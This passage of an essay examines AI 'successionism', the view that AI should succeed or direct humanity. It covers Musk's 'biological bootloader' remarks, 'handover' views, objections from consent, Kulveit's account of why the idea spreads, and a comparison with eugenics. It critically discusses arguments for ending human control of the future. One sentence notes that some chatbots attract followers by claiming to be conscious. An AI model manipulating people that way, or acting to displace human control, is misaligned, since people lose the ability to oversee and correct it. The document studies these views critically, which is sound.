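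Teslo thinks a different view, "handover", is much more widespread. Its supporters want humanity to survive but to let a benevolent AI direct its future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has denied that he or the company does. Counting handover supporters as successionists would greatly exaggerate how many people accept human extinction, though both groups would end human control of the future.

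### The biological bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then stops running. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis, traces how Musk has used the word. In 2014 he said he hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that unfortunately it looked more and more likely that they were. In 2025 he repeated the forecast without saying he hoped it was wrong or calling it unfortunate. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

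Several readers took Elon Musk's description of humanity as a biological bootloader for machine intelligence as an endorsement of replacing humanity. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as writing that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. Marcus also offered a weaker reading, that Musk had at least conceded our replacement, because "bootloaders exist to be replaced". Teslo thinks Musk has made peace with the possibility. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says Musk recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety.

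The post is too short to settle this. In it, Musk describes what would count as success for a bootloader without saying that humanity should be one, and a bootloader stays on the computer after it has finished running. But he had already said that humanity increasingly appears to be one, and his test for success doesn't mention whether any people are still alive. It seems fair to conclude that he now sees something to celebrate in an outcome he used to dread, but not that he wants anyone to die.

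Davis makes the attitude easier to understand by pointing out that people often act as bootloaders for others, as the immigrants who came through Ellis Island did. But those immigrants chose to go, many for the sake of children they loved, and they were not serving a process that had no further use for their families.

### People who have not agreed

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) lists Musk's post among the things that moved him to declare "I do not consent" shortly before his daughter's birth. He also denies that anyone can take a "view from nowhere" about humanity, which conflicts with Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe. Torres argues that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. They cite no poll, but it would be very surprising if a majority wanted this.

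Sutton answers worries about control of AI by pointing out that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. This is true, but it is no reason to accept having no say over AI.

Even if large changes never have everyone's consent, people have a much stronger claim to refuse one that could kill them or permanently end their say in how they live. Nobody asked grooms and blacksmiths whether cars should replace horses. They lost their trade but kept their lives and their vote, and they could find other work.

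Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He also denies that people alive today have any right to end humanity on behalf of all later generations and against their ancestors' wishes. This second argument goes further than an appeal to consent and is less convincing, because we often ignore our ancestors' wishes, for instance about religion, and people who never exist cannot complain that we decided for them. If everyone alive freely chose succession, the objection from consent would no longer apply, and anyone still opposed would need another reason, such as partiality towards humanity.

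### Why the idea spreads

In Kulveit's view, successionism would spread even if it were false, because it relieves discomfort. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could destroy humanity, but they want to see themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought that machines will make their skills pointless, dread extinction, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Many have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Believing that AI is our rightful heir resolves all of these tensions, because it lets people see the builders as heroes with history on their side and expect a good future.

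On this account, the ideology can develop without anyone designing it. People combine existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to speciesism, the view of AIs as our children and belief in inevitable progress, and the combinations that bring the most relief spread furthest. AI systems may contribute, since some chatbots attract followers by claiming to be conscious.

Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people closest to the technology. Laboratory staff attended Faggella's symposium, which fits this expectation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who already like the idea of superintelligent machines are more likely to build them.

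One critic objected in the comments that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about the appeal of AI safety. Belief in a coming catastrophe can also make people feel heroic. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about ideas of AI doom. His account can't show that successionism is false, and he leaves the case against it to a short appendix. But the account gives people, especially those who work in AI, a reason to be suspicious when they find successionism attractive. In biology, a species' success in spreading doesn't prove its merit, and Kulveit's account applies the same point to ideas.

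### Is successionism a form of eugenics?

Torres calls the project of replacing biological humans "digital eugenics". Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain groups to dominate within the human species, while digital eugenicists want a new species to dominate all of us. Torres applies the term both to people who want to upload their own minds to computers and to people who want to build separate AIs to replace us.

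The two movements rank beings in a similar way. Eugenicists judged people by intelligence and health. Faggella, quoted by Kulveit, looks forward to minds with moral standing "above man as man is above rodents". Both movements also appeal to a next stage of evolution that people can hasten. Francis Galton wrote in 1904 that people might do "providently, quickly, and kindly" what nature does slowly and ruthlessly, and he hoped eugenics would become like a new religion. Sutton celebrates the change from blind copying to design, and Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion".

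The comparison is weaker for victims and methods. American states sterilised particular people against their will because officials considered them worse than their neighbours. Most successionists don't rank living people against one another, because they think AI could surpass all of us. Shiller rules out force, and Sutton wants change to be voluntary. Shiller and Faggella also care about how well future minds will live, whereas the officials who ran Germany's killing programme asked whether a patient could work. The biologist's expectation that only a select group would make it through the merger with AI is closer to the older eugenics, as is Druggan's willingness to accept the killing of everyone.

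People can use violence in the name of a peaceful theory. Galton mostly proposed encouraging gifted people to marry and have children, and compulsory laws came later. The resemblance to eugenics is therefore a good reason to ask successionists what they would do about people who refused. But it doesn't refute Shiller or Faggella, whose arguments should be judged on their premises.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term hides how many people in Silicon Valley would end our species in some other way. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has said that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Torres doubts that an uploaded mind would be the same person as the original, since a computer could run two copies at once. If Torres is right, people who uploaded themselves to survive would die and leave digital successors behind.

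Torres prefers the broader label "pro-extinctionism". They distinguish the replacement view, that posthumans should take our place, from the coexistence view, that posthumans and ordinary humans could live side by side. But Torres considers coexistence totally implausible, because posthumans would have no reason to keep people who were "useless and in the way".

Torres, one of successionism's fiercest critics, is here relying on the same claim that useless groups do not survive. The claim has the same problem as before, because whether the powerful remove useless people depends on what they want and whether anyone can stop them. Torres may be right to fear the worst, but calling people pro-extinction because they hope for coexistence and wrongly expect it confuses a mistaken prediction with a desire for extinction.
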